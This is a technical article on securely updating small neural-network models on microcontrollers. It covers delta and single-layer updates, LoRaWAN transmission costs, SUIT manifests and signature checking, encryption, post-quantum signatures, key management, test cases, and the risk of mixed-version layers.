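Compiling the code this way fixes the order of the operations, the shapes of the arrays and their memory allocation when the developer builds the firmware. New weights can replace the old ones if their number and type stay the same. Adding outputs to a layer requires new code for that layer and the next, and perhaps more RAM. Even adding one word to a keyword spotter lengthens the final output, and the application has to handle the extra number.

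The network stack, SUIT code and cryptography take up roughly 55 KB of flash, which is about 5% of a 1 MB chip but 21% of the 256 KB on the device in the Eclipse diagram. That would be a poor use of flash for a developer who only wanted to send small layers. But a device that accepts signed firmware updates needs most of this code anyway, so accepting layers as well may add much less code.

RIOT-ML's measuring tools also help with the risk that a valid update will run badly on some of the boards in a fleet. In *U-TOE*, the researchers ran each model ten times on random inputs and recorded how much time, flash and RAM it needed. The memory used by LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, differed little between boards with Arm processors. Speed varied much more. A RISC-V board had the highest clock speed but was the slowest, because it read its program and data from external flash and the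 researchers had turned off the cache. A developer who tested an update on only one type of board would miss such differences.

RIOT-ML needs more security testing before products rely on it. In 2024, Huckelberry and colleagues warned that outside developers had not examined it thoroughly and that its extra functions might create new weaknesses. The example code for RIOT's *suit_update* carries a warning that it isn't ready for production. It uses the ninth draft of the SUIT manifest format, which had reached draft 32 by December 2024, according to a publication list from TinyPART, a related research project. Neither warning identifies a particular flaw in layer updates.

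### Sending only the differences

A delta update contains instructions for turning the old version into the new one. For example, suppose a developer changes 382 consecutive bytes near the end of a 66,368-byte model. The instructions could be to copy the first 62,728 bytes, insert 382 new ones, skip the 382 they replace and copy the remaining 3,258.

De Simone and colleagues' tool, bpatch, uses only copying and inserting, and saves space by storing each number in only as many bits as it needs. They tested it on 173 pairs of firmware versions. For minor updates to programs on the beehive monitor's type of chip, the recipe was about 18 times smaller than the new image on average. When more than 20% of the firmware had changed, it was only 2.3 times smaller. With a faster but less thorough search for differences, the recipe for such large changes was slightly bigger than the image.

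Small changes to source code can produce many differences in the firmware because they shift the addresses of other functions and data. Storing the model in a separate file avoids this problem when the network keeps its shape. But retraining the whole network can change weights everywhere, leaving little of the old file for a delta update to reuse. Delta updates work best when the developer keeps most of the weights fixed during retraining.

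The device usually rebuilds the complete new version before switching to it. The beehive monitor needs room for the old firmware, the recipe and the new firmware at the same time, so a delta takes more temporary storage than a full update. The device also needs a program that follows instructions from the update. The published outline of bpatch includes no check that the lengths in a recipe stay within the old firmware or the space for the new one. De Simone and colleagues left security out of their project. In a real product, the device should verify who made the recipe before following it, and then verify the finished firmware, since a genuine recipe applied to the wrong firmware version gives the wrong result.

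Felix Galindo's *TinyMLDelta* (2025) applies the same idea to TensorFlow Lite Micro models. The device copies the current model to a second slot, changes the bytes listed in the patch, checks the result and switches slots. It keeps a journal of its progress so it can recover from a power cut. In the project's demonstration, a 474-byte patch updated a 66,368-byte model, which reduced transmitted data by 99.3%. The demonstration ran on a computer with simulated flash. All the changes were in one place, so it doesn't show how large a patch would be after ordinary retraining.

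The patch format has fields for checking compatibility with the interpreter's version, the operators the model needs, the size of the arena, and the format of the inputs and outputs. A change that exceeds what the firmware supports in any of these requires new firmware. But the demonstration patch can't have contained all four values. Its headers take 88 of its 474 bytes and the new data takes 382, which leaves 4 bytes for values that need at least 14. The project's description also lists the tool for reading such values from a model as "future use", and doesn't specify whether a device would reject a patch that lacks them.

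In the November 2025 version, the integrity check is CRC32, a checksum that an attacker can recalculate after changing the patch. Galindo planned to add the SHA-256 hash and "AES-CMAC signatures". AES-CMAC is a message authentication code, not a signature, so it would depend on a secret key stored in every device. The article *TinyMLDelta Brings Safe, Lightweight Updates to Edge AI* describes how the design handles power cuts and incompatible firmware. "Safe" is a reasonable word for those protections, but the checks in this version wouldn't stop an attacker.

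### What an 816-byte layer saves

Consider a keyword spotter whose final layer has 64 inputs and 12 classes. It has 64 × 12 = 768 weights, or 768 bytes with 8-bit weights. The 12 biases take 4 bytes each, or 48 bytes, bringing the layer to 816 bytes. Assume the whole model is 50,000 bytes and the firmware image, including the model, is 140,000 bytes.

The final layer can hold most of a model's parameters. In a speech model from Silicon Labs' *Update Model Parameters API Examples*, it holds 16,004 of the 16,684 parameters because it connects 4,000 inputs to four classes. Sending only that layer would save about 4% compared with sending all the parameters.

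LoRaWAN is a good test of the savings because it is slow. Its spreading factor, a setting from 7 to 12, determines how long each transmitted symbol lasts. Higher settings reach further but send data more slowly. De Simone and colleagues used a spreading factor of 9, which lets each message carry 112 bytes of update data and 3 bytes of fragment information. LoRaWAN's header and authentication code add 13 bytes, for a total of 128.

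The formula in Borkotoky (2025), in *Balancing the Energy Consumption and Latency of Over-the-Air Firmware Updates in LoRaWAN*, gives the time on air. With the usual bandwidth of 125 kHz, these are the steps:

- Length of a symbol: 2⁹ ÷ 125,000 = 4.096 milliseconds
- Preamble, which lets the receiver synchronise: 12.25 symbols = 50 milliseconds
- Data: 8 + 5 × ⌈(2 × 128 − 9 + 11) ÷ 9⌉ = 153 symbols = 627 milliseconds

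The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the factor of 5 includes one bit of error correction for every four bits of data. The message takes 0.677 seconds in total.

The transmitter then has to wait, because radio rules limit the share of time it may transmit. De Simone and colleagues allowed 530 messages an hour, or about one every 7 seconds, which means transmitting roughly 10% of the time. Borkotoky uses a stricter limit of 1%. The table shows both limits, and its charge values are based on De Simone and colleagues' figure of 15.59 mAh for 1,249 messages.

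| | Final layer | Whole model | Whole firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 816 bytes | 50,000 bytes | 140,000 bytes |
| Messages | 8 | 447 | 1,250 |
| Time on air | 5.4 seconds | 5.0 minutes | 14.1 minutes |
| Delivery, one message every 7 seconds | 56 seconds | 52 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Delivery with a 1% limit | 9 minutes | 8.4 hours | 23.5 hours |
| Battery charge, one message every 7 seconds | 0.10 mAh | 5.6 mAh | 15.6 mAh |
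| Flash erased, in 4 KB pages | 1 page | 13 pages | 35 pages |

These figures leave out lost messages and the manifest. A 300-byte manifest would add three messages, which hardly matters for a model that needs 447 but would raise the layer's total from 8 to 11.

Devices far from the transmitter may need a spreading factor of 12. Each message then takes about 2.8 seconds and carries only 48 bytes of the update. If the transmitter can send 10% of the time, sending the layer would take about 8 minutes and sending the whole model about 8 hours.

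A faster radio makes the choice less important. Sending 50 KB over IEEE 802.15.4, the radio link Zigbee uses, takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to slides published by the IACR, an association of cryptography researchers. At that rate the layer would take about a second. Saving a minute of transmission is probably not worth the complexity of layer updates if the developer sends a new model only a few times a year.

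The saving in flash is smaller than the saving in radio time. The layer is 1.6% of the model, but the device must erase a 4 KB page to change its 816 bytes. If the page also contains other layers, the device must save and rewrite the remaining 3,280 bytes. If the layer crosses a page boundary, the device must erase two pages. Giving the layer its own page avoids both problems but wastes most of the page. To apply TinyMLDelta's 474-byte patch, the device copies the entire 66,368-byte model to the other slot, where it covers 17 pages, so the patch doesn't reduce the erased area.

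Rajapakse and colleagues warn that constant writing eventually wears out a microcontroller's storage. This is a minor concern for occasional updates, because many chips are rated for about 10,000 erases per page and a weekly update for ten years needs only 520. Wear could matter more for a device that stores new weights every few minutes as it learns.

### Energy and delay in practice

De Simone and colleagues measured the current that the beehive monitor draws and used it to estimate the charge needed for eight firmware updates. Sending the full image took 114 to 149 minutes and used 12.2 to 15.9 mAh. With bpatch, the same updates took 8 to 46 minutes and used 0.9 to 4.9 mAh, making them 2.5 to 18 times faster.

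Most of the energy used in an update goes to keeping the monitor's radio listening continuously. The monitor draws about 6,460 microamps while listening, compared with 1.75 in its normal sleep state. A full update uses 15.6 mAh, as much charge as a year of sleep, while the smallest delta update uses about as much as 20 days of sleep. Rebuilding the firmware from the delta takes around 5 seconds and adds only 0.017 mAh. These estimates don't include setting up the transfer or restarting the device.

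A transmitter can send one update to many devices at once, which favours an update that all of them can use. Devices that have missed different updates are running different versions, and each version needs its own delta. With 20 versions and 70 messages per delta, the transmitter would send 1,400 messages, more than the 1,250 for a full image that works on every device. Each device would still save energy with deltas if it listened only to its own. Single-layer updates have a similar problem when devices no longer have the same set of layers.

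Borkotoky proposes a schedule that starts with a low spreading factor, so that nearby devices finish quickly, and then raises it in steps for distant ones. The developer can choose settings that deliver an urgent security fix sooner but use more energy. The transmitter sends combinations of several fragments to replace lost messages, and a device can reconstruct the update once it has enough of them. *Accelerating Update Broadcasts Over LoRaWAN Downlink via D2D Cooperation* (2026) adds help from other devices in the network and reports substantially faster updates without new base stations.

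Devices that harvest energy from light or movement have to allow for power interruptions. The survey *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two methods of updating LeNet-5 on such devices. If power runs low, FLoRa has to collect a whole block of code again, and restarting takes about 67.5 millijoules. The other method saves its progress and needs about 2.5 millijoules to restart. Saving progress lets the device update the model in small blocks, but much of the benefit is lost if the device has to restart after each one.

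### What accuracy a partial update gives up

A small update is useful only if the resulting model is good enough. Changing only the final layer keeps the features that the earlier layers detect and combines them in a new way. This may be enough to correct a keyword spotter that confuses two words, but it is less likely to help if a new microphone changes the sound so much that the earlier layers no longer pick out useful features.

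A developer can also update selected weights instead of whole layers. In *Deep Partial Updating* (2020), an early example, a server retrains the full network, estimates how much each weight contributes to the improvement, and sends only the most important ones. The paper reports accuracy similar to that of a full update while changing a small share of the weights.

Their networks were much larger than those on microcontrollers. One, a version of VGGNet for recognising small images, took up 56 MB, over a thousand times the size of the 50,000-byte model in the example. Large networks often have many weights they can do without, so changing a small share of them may be enough. The result may not hold for compact networks, which have fewer unneeded weights.

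Replacing individual weights also takes extra data, because the update has to include the position of each new value. In a model with 50,000 weights, a position takes 2 bytes and an 8-bit value takes 1. Changing 1% of the weights therefore takes 1,500 bytes, nearly twice the size of the 816-byte layer. With this format, the update is smaller than the full model only if fewer than a third of the weights change. The changed weights are also likely to be spread over all 13 pages, in which case the device has to erase as much flash as for a full update.

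Quantising a retrained layer can also make the model less accurate. If the developer retrains the final layer in floating point, the new weights may need a different scale. Keeping the old scale could cut off large weights or round small ones to zero, while changing it means sending the new scale too. The developer should compare the full and partial updates after quantisation, using the exact layers that will be on the device. A problem with one word may not show up in overall accuracy, so the test should also report results for each class.

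### Separating security fixes from new features

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives developers a legal reason to consider how they divide updates. It covers most products with software that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from feature updates, so customers don't have to accept new features to get a security fix.

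The Act came into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using and severe security incidents. The rule on separate updates applies from 11 December 2027. It covers products that reach the market from that date, and older ones that the manufacturer substantially modifies afterwards.

A developer can follow this rule and still send whole firmware images. To fix a bug in the radio code, they can take the previous release, including its old model, change only the faulty code and build a new image. They then have to maintain an older release alongside the one with new features, but the device doesn't need to be able to update its parts separately.

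Storing the model separately from the firmware makes it easier to update either one alone. A developer can fix the radio code and leave the model untouched, so customers' keyword spotters don't suddenly behave differently. The developer can also remove a model with a backdoor without changing the firmware.

A new model may be both a security update and a feature update. For example, retraining might remove a backdoor and also add two words to those the model recognises. To release the two changes separately, the developer would need to train one model that only fixes the backdoor and another that also recognises the new words. Even retraining intended only as a security fix can change the model's answers to ordinary inputs. Replacing a single layer limits which weights change, but it can still affect every answer.

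Separate updates also increase the number of combinations to test. If a developer supports four firmware versions and lets customers choose any of five models, there are 20 pairs. If each model also has three layers with two versions each, there are eight versions of every model and 160 combinations. The developer can avoid most of this testing by approving only certain combinations and having the device refuse the rest.

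## Signing an update and checking it on the device

An encrypted connection protects an update only between the two machines it connects, and a model often passes through several machines on its way to the device. The developer uploads it to an update server, other servers may cache copies, and a gateway in the customer's building may receive it over the internet and send it on by radio. Even if every connection uses TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, an attacker who breaks into one of these machines can change the model there.

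If the developer signs the update itself, the device can check it regardless of the route it took. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), which defines the format of the SUIT manifest, gives this as a reason to start protection with the developer. Developers can then store updates on servers they don't trust. A break-in there causes nothing worse than a denial of service, but only if the developer has also encrypted the model.

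### Whether TLS fits on a microcontroller

TLS appears to fit on the microcontrollers that Huckelberry and colleagues discuss, although they write that protocols like it "cannot be implemented on these constrained devices". The three boards they list have 340 KB to 1 MB of RAM and 1 or 2 MB of flash, and the smallest figure they give for Mbed TLS is 45 KB. Even their crowded keyword-spotting device has about 312 KB of flash and 104 KB of RAM left.

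*Low-Power IoT Communication Security* (2020) measured how much memory TLS 1.3 uses. With Mbed TLS and elliptic-curve keys, it took about 53 KB of flash and a peak of 22 KB of RAM, roughly a sixth of the free flash and a fifth of the free RAM on the keyword-spotting device. If the device and server already shared a secret key, it took 23 KB of flash and 16 KB of RAM. OTA-TinyML already downloads models over HTTPS, and its smallest test board has 192 KB of RAM.

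Some devices don't have enough free RAM for TLS. *Where the SRAM Goes* (2026) compares two versions of the same networked firmware on a chip with 64 KB of RAM. The version written in C with the FreeRTOS operating system leaves 1,760 bytes free, but the smallest TLS library considered needs at least 10,000. The version written in Rust with the Embassy framework leaves 50,968 bytes, enough for several TLS libraries. So whether TLS fits depends as much on the rest of the firmware as on the chip. Developers can sign updates without TLS, and should do so even if TLS fits.

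### What a manifest contains

The device receives the manifest before the model. Moran and colleagues' draft includes a complete signed example manifest for downloading and installing one 34,768-byte image. The manifest is 272 bytes, including 76 bytes for the signature and its labels.

| Field | In the example | What the device does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature wrapper | A SHA-256 digest of the manifest and a 64-byte signature | Checks that the digest matches and that a trusted key made the signature |
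| Format version | 1 | Stops if it doesn't support this version |
| Sequence number | 1 | Refuses a number lower than its current one |
| Components | One, with the identifier 00 | Finds the part of its software that the update replaces |
| Vendor and class identifiers | Two values of 16 bytes each | Compares them with its own |
| Image digest and size | A SHA-256 digest and 34,768 bytes | Uses them to check the download |
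| Install commands | An address, "fetch" and "compare digest" | Downloads the image and checks it |
| Validate command | "Compare digest" | Checks the image again once it is in place |
| Invoke command | None | Would start the image if it were a program to run |

The signature covers the digest of the manifest, and the manifest contains the digest of the image. The device can therefore verify a model of any size with one signature check and two hash calculations. The download address in the example begins with "http" rather than "https", but the device would still detect tampering because a changed file would not match the digest.

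The manifest's commands form a short program. Some commands test conditions, such as whether the device belongs to the right class, and others perform actions, such as copying data or starting code. The software that runs these commands could have bugs, so the draft requires the device to verify the signature before it parses any part of the manifest.

Developers can also attach a description for people to read. A server can remove it before sending the manifest to the device without invalidating the signature, because the signed part contains only the description's digest. In one of the draft's examples, removing the description and the installation commands reduces the manifest from 923 bytes to 333.

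A small update can be sent in the same package as its manifest. The draft allows a developer to put data directly into a command but recommends this only for tens of bytes, since the device may have to hold the whole manifest in memory while checking it. Attaching the data alongside the manifest would suit the 816-byte keyword layer better.

A component can be code or data, so a model or a layer can be one. But none of the standard fields describes the operators a model needs, the size of its arena or its quantisation. Class identifiers can partly solve this. A device can have several, and the draft suggests changing the operating system's identifier whenever its programming interface changes. A developer could do the same for the interpreter, so that older firmware refuses a model it can't run.

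### From signing to the first inference

Suppose a developer has a new 50,000-byte model for a keyword spotter, whose last accepted manifest had sequence number 7.

1. The developer tests the quantised model, calculates its digest and puts it in a manifest with sequence number 8. They sign the manifest on a machine separate from the update server, then upload the manifest and the model.
2. The device downloads the manifest, checks its digest and verifies the signature with a public key installed at the factory. It refuses a manifest that an attacker wrote or altered.
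3. The device reads the sequence number. If an attacker has replayed the manifest with number 6, the device refuses it even though the signature is genuine.
4. The device checks that the signing key has permission to replace the model and that the vendor and class identifiers match. It refuses a genuine update for another product here.
5. The device downloads the model into a spare slot. If the server sends more than 50,000 bytes, the device can stop.
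6. The device calculates the digest of the stored model and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the server, the gateway or someone on the radio link has changed a single bit, the device refuses the model and keeps using the old one.
7. The firmware gives the interpreter the address of the new model and restarts it. The manifest needs no invoke command because the model is data. The network then classifies its first second of sound.

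An altered model wastes more of the device's charge than an altered manifest because the device detects the change only after downloading the whole model. Over the LoRaWAN link in the earlier example, that download uses 5.6 mAh.

The manifest must not change between the signature check and the last use of its fields. If the device checks a manifest on an external flash chip and later reads it from there again, someone with access to the chip could replace the digest before the second read. Keeping the verified manifest in the microcontroller's own RAM prevents this.

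The device should repeat the digest check whenever it restarts. It must also confirm that the stored digest is still genuine, normally by checking the signature again. To save energy, Moran and colleagues allow the bootloader to add a message authentication code to the manifest after the first check and verify only that code at later restarts. This is secure only if the bootloader can keep its secret key from the rest of the software and from anyone who reads the flash.

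### Where the standard stands

SUIT includes several documents that differ in status. RFC 9019, from April 2021, describes an architecture for firmware updates. RFC 9124, from January 2022, is the information model that sets out the threats and requirements described earlier. Both are informational, meaning they give explanations and advice but aren't internet standards. Both are also about firmware, so a developer has to work out how their advice applies to a model.

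The IESG, which approves documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), approved draft 33 of the manifest format as a proposed standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. The format had reached draft 37 by 18 June 2026. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, a list of the working group's documents that includes a draft from 10 August 2026, shows that the format is not yet an RFC. It is in the RFC Editor's queue, waiting for another document that it refers to.

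Some protections are in separate drafts. Update expiry dates, for example, belong to an extension that the IESG was still evaluating in August. Without an expiry date, an attacker can keep a device offline and later give it an update that was current when the device lost contact but has since been withdrawn by the developer. The device may accept the update because the update's sequence number is higher than the last one the device saw. An expiry date prevents this only if the device has a reasonably accurate clock.

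A company that wants to adopt the format may also need legal advice. In its request for final comments, the IESG listed six intellectual property declarations that might apply.

### What checking costs

Zandberg, Schleiser and colleagues (2019) measured an early SUIT implementation in *Secure Firmware Updates for Constrained IoT Devices Using Open Standards*. They used RIOT on three boards, and the smallest had a 48 MHz processor, 32 KB of RAM and 256 KB of flash. On that board, adding secure updates increased the firmware from 43 to 59 KB. Two firmware slots and a bootloader took 121 KB of flash in total. The software needed about 20 KB of RAM, not counting memory allocated at run time. These figures are for a 2018 draft of the manifest format, so code for the current format may differ in size.

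Verification time depended heavily on the library. On the smallest board, checking an Ed25519 signature took 4.2 seconds with the compact C25519 library and 0.5 seconds with the faster Monocypher. Two years later, Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues repeated some of these tests for *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*. The table compares the two teams' results on the Nordic nRF52840. The draft's example manifests use ECDSA, another common elliptic-curve signature.

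| Library and signature | Time in 2019 | Time in 2021 | Flash in 2021 | Stack RAM in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C25519, Ed25519 | 1,938 ms | 1,953 ms | 5.1 KB | 1.3 KB |
| Monocypher, Ed25519 | 45 ms | 40 ms | 13.9 KB | 1.9 KB |
| TinyCrypt, ECDSA | 348 ms | 313 ms | 6.5 KB | 1.0 KB |

Monocypher is almost fifty times as fast as C25519 but uses about 9 KB more flash. Speed matters little for genuine updates over a slow radio, because even a two-second check is short compared with the 56 seconds needed to deliver the keyword layer over LoRaWAN, or the 52 minutes for the whole model.

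Verification time matters more if an attacker floods the device with false manifests, because the device has to check each signature before it can reject the manifest. On the smallest board with C25519, 15 false manifests would keep the processor busy for about a minute. Zandberg and colleagues suggest that the device accept manifests only through a management server that has already checked them. An authenticated connection to that server is then useful even though the device verifies the developer's signature itself. An attacker who takes over the server can flood the device again but still can't forge an update.

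### Encrypting the model

To keep the model secret from servers and gateways, the developer has to encrypt it before uploading it. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025) specifies how. The IESG has approved the specification as a proposed standard, and its announcement mentions machine learning models as something developers can encrypt this way. Like the manifest format, it was still in the RFC Editor's queue in August 2026.

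The developer encrypts the model once with a random key, then has to get that key to the devices. The specification offers two ways of doing so:

- AES Key Wrap uses a secret that the developer and the device already share. The developer encrypts the model's key with it, and the result takes 24 bytes for a 128-bit key.
- Ephemeral-static Diffie-Hellman uses a lasting key pair on the device. The developer creates a temporary key pair for the update and combines its private key with the device's public key. The device combines its own private key with the temporary public key and arrives at the same secret, which unlocks the model's key. The temporary public key adds 32 bytes with a common elliptic curve, and the device has to do another elliptic-curve calculation.

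With Diffie-Hellman, the developer can store a public key for each device instead of a shared secret, so stealing the database wouldn't help anyone decrypt a model.

Giving each device its own key limits the damage if someone extracts one, but it makes broadcasts longer. For 1,000 devices, the wrapped keys alone would take 24,000 bytes with AES Key Wrap. With Diffie-Hellman and a separate temporary key for each device, the total would be 56,000 bytes, more than the model itself. A single key for the whole fleet avoids this, but an attacker who extracts it from one device can read the model sent to every device. The attacker still can't forge updates, because signing uses a different key.

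If the manifest contains the digest of the decrypted model, the device can check exactly what it will run. But an eavesdropper who reads the manifest can then tell whether the model is identical to one they already have. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the manifest or sending it over TLS. Once the device has decrypted the model and written it to flash, its secrecy depends on the chip's protection against physical access.

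### Signatures that resist quantum computers

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve private key from its public key and use it to sign false updates. Nobody has built such a computer, but devices installed today may be in use for more than ten years. Banegas and colleagues tested Falcon, Dilithium and LMS, three signature schemes designed to resist this attack. NIST has since standardised a version of Dilithium as ML-DSA, and signatures from its smallest variant, ML-DSA-44, are the same size as the Dilithium signatures in the tests.

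These signatures are much larger than Ed25519's. The message counts in the table assume 112 bytes per message, as in the earlier LoRaWAN example, and a manifest of 208 bytes without its signature. The times and RAM figures are Banegas and colleagues' results for verification on the Nordic board.

| Signature | Size | Messages for the 816-byte layer | Messages for the 50,000-byte model | Time | Stack RAM |
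|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (Monocypher) | 64 bytes | 11 | 450 | 40 ms | 1.9 KB |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 16 | 455 | 15 ms | 4.7 KB |
| Dilithium | 2,420 bytes | 32 | 471 | 53 ms | 36.1 KB |
| LMS | 4,756 bytes | 53 | 492 | 123 ms | 1.6 KB |

An Ed25519 signature is 8% of the layer's size, while an ML-DSA-44 signature is three times the layer's size. Switching from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44 nearly triples the number of messages in a layer update but adds less than 5% to the number in a whole-model update. Sending the ML-DSA-44 signature would use up much of the radio time that layer updates save. A developer could recover some of that time by sending several changed layers under one signature.

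Dilithium's main problem on a microcontroller is that it needs 36 KB of RAM, more than the total memory of the RISC-V board in the tests. Banegas and colleagues also tried doing part of the calculation in advance and storing the result in flash, which reduced the RAM to 19.5 KB and the time to 23 milliseconds. But the stored result works for only one public key, so replacing the key means replacing the result too.

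They recommend Falcon for small updates that don't contain the cryptographic code and LMS for small firmware images that do, because their Falcon library took 57.6 KB of flash. That comparison is unfair to Falcon because the library includes code for making signatures, which a device that only checks updates doesn't need. On the RISC-V board, where the signing code wouldn't fit, Falcon's verification code took only 11.1 KB, less than the 15.9 KB for LMS.

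The security of LMS depends only on its hash function, which cryptographers understand better than the mathematics behind Falcon. But an LMS key can make only a limited number of signatures, and the signer has to record which parts of the key they have used. If they restore an old backup and use the same part twice, an attacker may be able to forge a signature.

Banegas and colleagues argue for building in quantum resistance from the start, because securely replacing the key later may be impossible or undesirable. Zandberg and colleagues' design allows a later switch through a firmware update that brings new cryptographic code and a new key. This works for devices that have enough spare memory and receive the update before anyone can forge the old signatures. A device stored in a warehouse until then would miss the update. For the transition, the manifest format allows two types of signature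 on the same update, though sending both makes the manifest even longer.

### Protecting and replacing the signing key

Zandberg and colleagues' prototype trusts a single key, and they acknowledge that nothing protects the devices if an attacker obtains it. The developer should keep the key off the update server, preferably in a hardware security module. An attacker may be able to use such a module without extracting the key, so a person should also compare the digest with that of the tested model before approving each signature.

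In the prototype, the public key is part of the firmware. To replace it, the developer puts the new public key in a new firmware image and signs that image with the old private key. Devices that install this firmware accept only updates signed with the new key. A device that was offline at the time still accepts only updates signed with the old key, so the developer has to keep the changeover firmware available. If a device later returns to its previous firmware, it also returns to the old key.

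A model-only or single-layer update can't replace a key stored in the firmware, so a developer who sends only model updates after installation still needs either a way to update the firmware or a separate, protected place for keys.

This method fails if the developer has lost the only copy of the private key, because nobody can sign the changeover firmware. If an attacker has stolen the key, the developer can still sign that firmware, but so can the attacker, who could install their own public key and lock the developer out. To handle either case, the device needs a second public key from the beginning. The developer keeps the matching private key offline, in a different place, and uses it only to replace the everyday signing key. The device must not accept a replacement for the second key that is signed with the everyday key.

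The manifest format leaves most key management to the developer. Moran and colleagues list key protection as a matter for each implementation, and refer to a separate draft for a way to pass authority from one key to another. The developer should rehearse a key replacement on test devices before selling the product, because they can't add a second key after losing the first.

### Testing the checks

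Installing a valid update shows only that the device can accept updates. To find out whether it refuses bad ones, the tester has to send updates that each have one fault, and re-sign any update whose fault would otherwise invalidate the signature. For example, if the tester changes the class identifier without re-signing, the device will refuse the manifest because of its signature, and the test won't show whether the device checks the class.

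| Test | Sign again? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Change one bit of the manifest | No | Refusal before the model download |
| Remove the signature | No | Refusal before the model download |
| Sign with an untrusted key | Yes, with that key | Refusal before the model download |
| Use an old sequence number | Yes | Refusal before the model download |
| Use another product's class identifier | Yes | Refusal before the model download |
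| Name a component that the key may not replace | Yes | Refusal before the model download |
| Change one bit of the model on the server | No | Refusal after the download, with the old model still running |
| Change one bit of the installed model in flash, then restart | No | Refusal to load the model |
| Send false manifests repeatedly | No | The device keeps working, and the tester records the battery use |

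Removing the signature is an important test because the format's grammar allows a manifest with no signatures. The draft separately requires the device to reject such a manifest. A careless program that only checks the signatures in the list could accept it, because none would fail.

The tester can use the private key printed in the draft, with which all its examples are signed, as the untrusted key. If a developer copied the matching public key during early work and forgot to remove it, the device would accept updates from anyone who has read the draft.

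The tester should record why the device refused each update. A device with a broken download function would pass most of these tests, so each series should end by confirming that a valid update installs and runs.

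## Keeping separately updated layers consistent

A valid signature on a layer proves that the developer approved that layer, but not that it belongs with the others on the device. If the developer signs each layer separately, a device can end up with a mixed-version model, a network of layers from different releases that nobody has tested together. A whole-model update avoids this because one digest covers all the layers.

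### How genuine layers make an untested model

Suppose a keyword spotter has six layers, and the developer has published three releases, each containing a new, separately signed version of every layer. A device can hold any of three versions of each layer, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible models. The developer tested and released only three of them, but the other 726 also pass every signature check.

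An attacker who controls a gateway can choose among these models without any keys. If the device left the factory with release 1, the attacker can keep a layer at that release by dropping both of its updates, move it to release 2 by delivering only the first, or move it to release 3 by delivering the latest. Because they can choose separately for each of the six layers, they can produce any of the 729 models.

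Refusing old versions doesn't stop an attacker from mixing layers from different releases, because no layer has to move backwards. A single sequence number for the whole device doesn't stop it either, because the attacker can deliver the chosen release 2 layers before the chosen release 3 layers, so the numbers always rise. These rules do limit the attacker to 2⁶ = 64 models once every layer has reached release 2. Without them, the attacker can replay old layers and return to any of the 729 models at any time.

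If the updates are unencrypted, the attacker can also search in advance for the most useful combination, which might be a model that works well but misses one word. Testing all 729 models on 1,000 recordings takes 729,000 runs. At 50 milliseconds each, one microcontroller could finish in about ten hours, and a laptop would be much faster.

Mixed models can also appear without an attacker. A device that replaces six layers one at a time passes through five mixtures, and it may run one of them for days if the radio link fails. Two sources of updates, such as a gateway and a phone app, could each install part of a different release.

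Engineers have dealt with the same problem in larger systems. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that an updater has to authenticate the content of updates, their timeliness and "the correct combination of updates". None of the programming-language library managers they examined authenticated the combination. They designed The Update Framework (TUF) to protect all three. In what TUF's *Security* page calls a "mix-and-match" attack, the attacker presents files that were never in the repository at the same time.

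The closest parallel to updating single layers is updating a car, which contains many small computers with separate software. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapts TUF for cars and describes two attacks that don't require a signing key. In a partial bundle installation attack, the attacker blocks the latest updates to some of the computers. A power failure can have the same effect. In a mixed-bundles attack, the attacker sends different computers updates from different bundles. Either attack may leave the car with parts that no longer work together.

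Applying these attacks to layers is an inference from how the updates work. Kuppusamy and colleagues analysed car updates, and Huckelberry and colleagues warned about RIOT-ML's extra functions but did not report an attack on a deployed single-layer updater.

### How badly a mixed model performs

Some mixtures of layer versions would work almost as well as a real release, and others would be useless. The best evidence comes from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* by Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019). They trained image classifiers and saved the weights after each pass through the training data. They then reset one layer to an earlier saved version, left the others fully trained, and measured accuracy without further training.

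In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its state before training was very damaging, but resetting any later layer did little harm. VGG networks, which have many more layers, showed a similar pattern. In ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry data past some layers, the sensitive layers were spread through the network.

The table gives the average error rates after resetting one block of layers in a ResNet to its state before training. The averages leave out the first block in each stage of the network.

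| Network and images | Error of the full network | Average error with one block reset |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

The deeper network tolerated the change better, and both networks tolerated it less on ImageNet, the harder dataset. Zhang and colleagues also found that wider networks were more robust than narrow ones, in which every layer contributed to the answer. Networks on microcontrollers are small and have little spare capacity, so they probably tolerate an old layer less well than these large classifiers do.

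Testing one old layer at a time isn't enough. Resetting all the individually harmless layers of ResNet152 together made the network perform poorly, while resetting about half of its layers in a different grouping hurt performance much less. A developer who finds that layers 4 and 5 can each be out of date without harm therefore still doesn't know what happens when both are.

The experiment mixed layers from a single training run, and layers from real releases may differ more. If the developer trains a new release from a fresh random start, feature 12 might respond to a hum in one release and to a hiss in the next. The following layer has learned weights for particular positions, so it would treat the hiss as a hum. In the digit network, replacing any layer with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Researchers sometimes join parts of different networks by training a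 small extra layer, called a stitch, to translate between them. A mixed-version model on a device has no stitch. Even with one, according to *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025), layers with very different features can't always be joined without a loss of performance.

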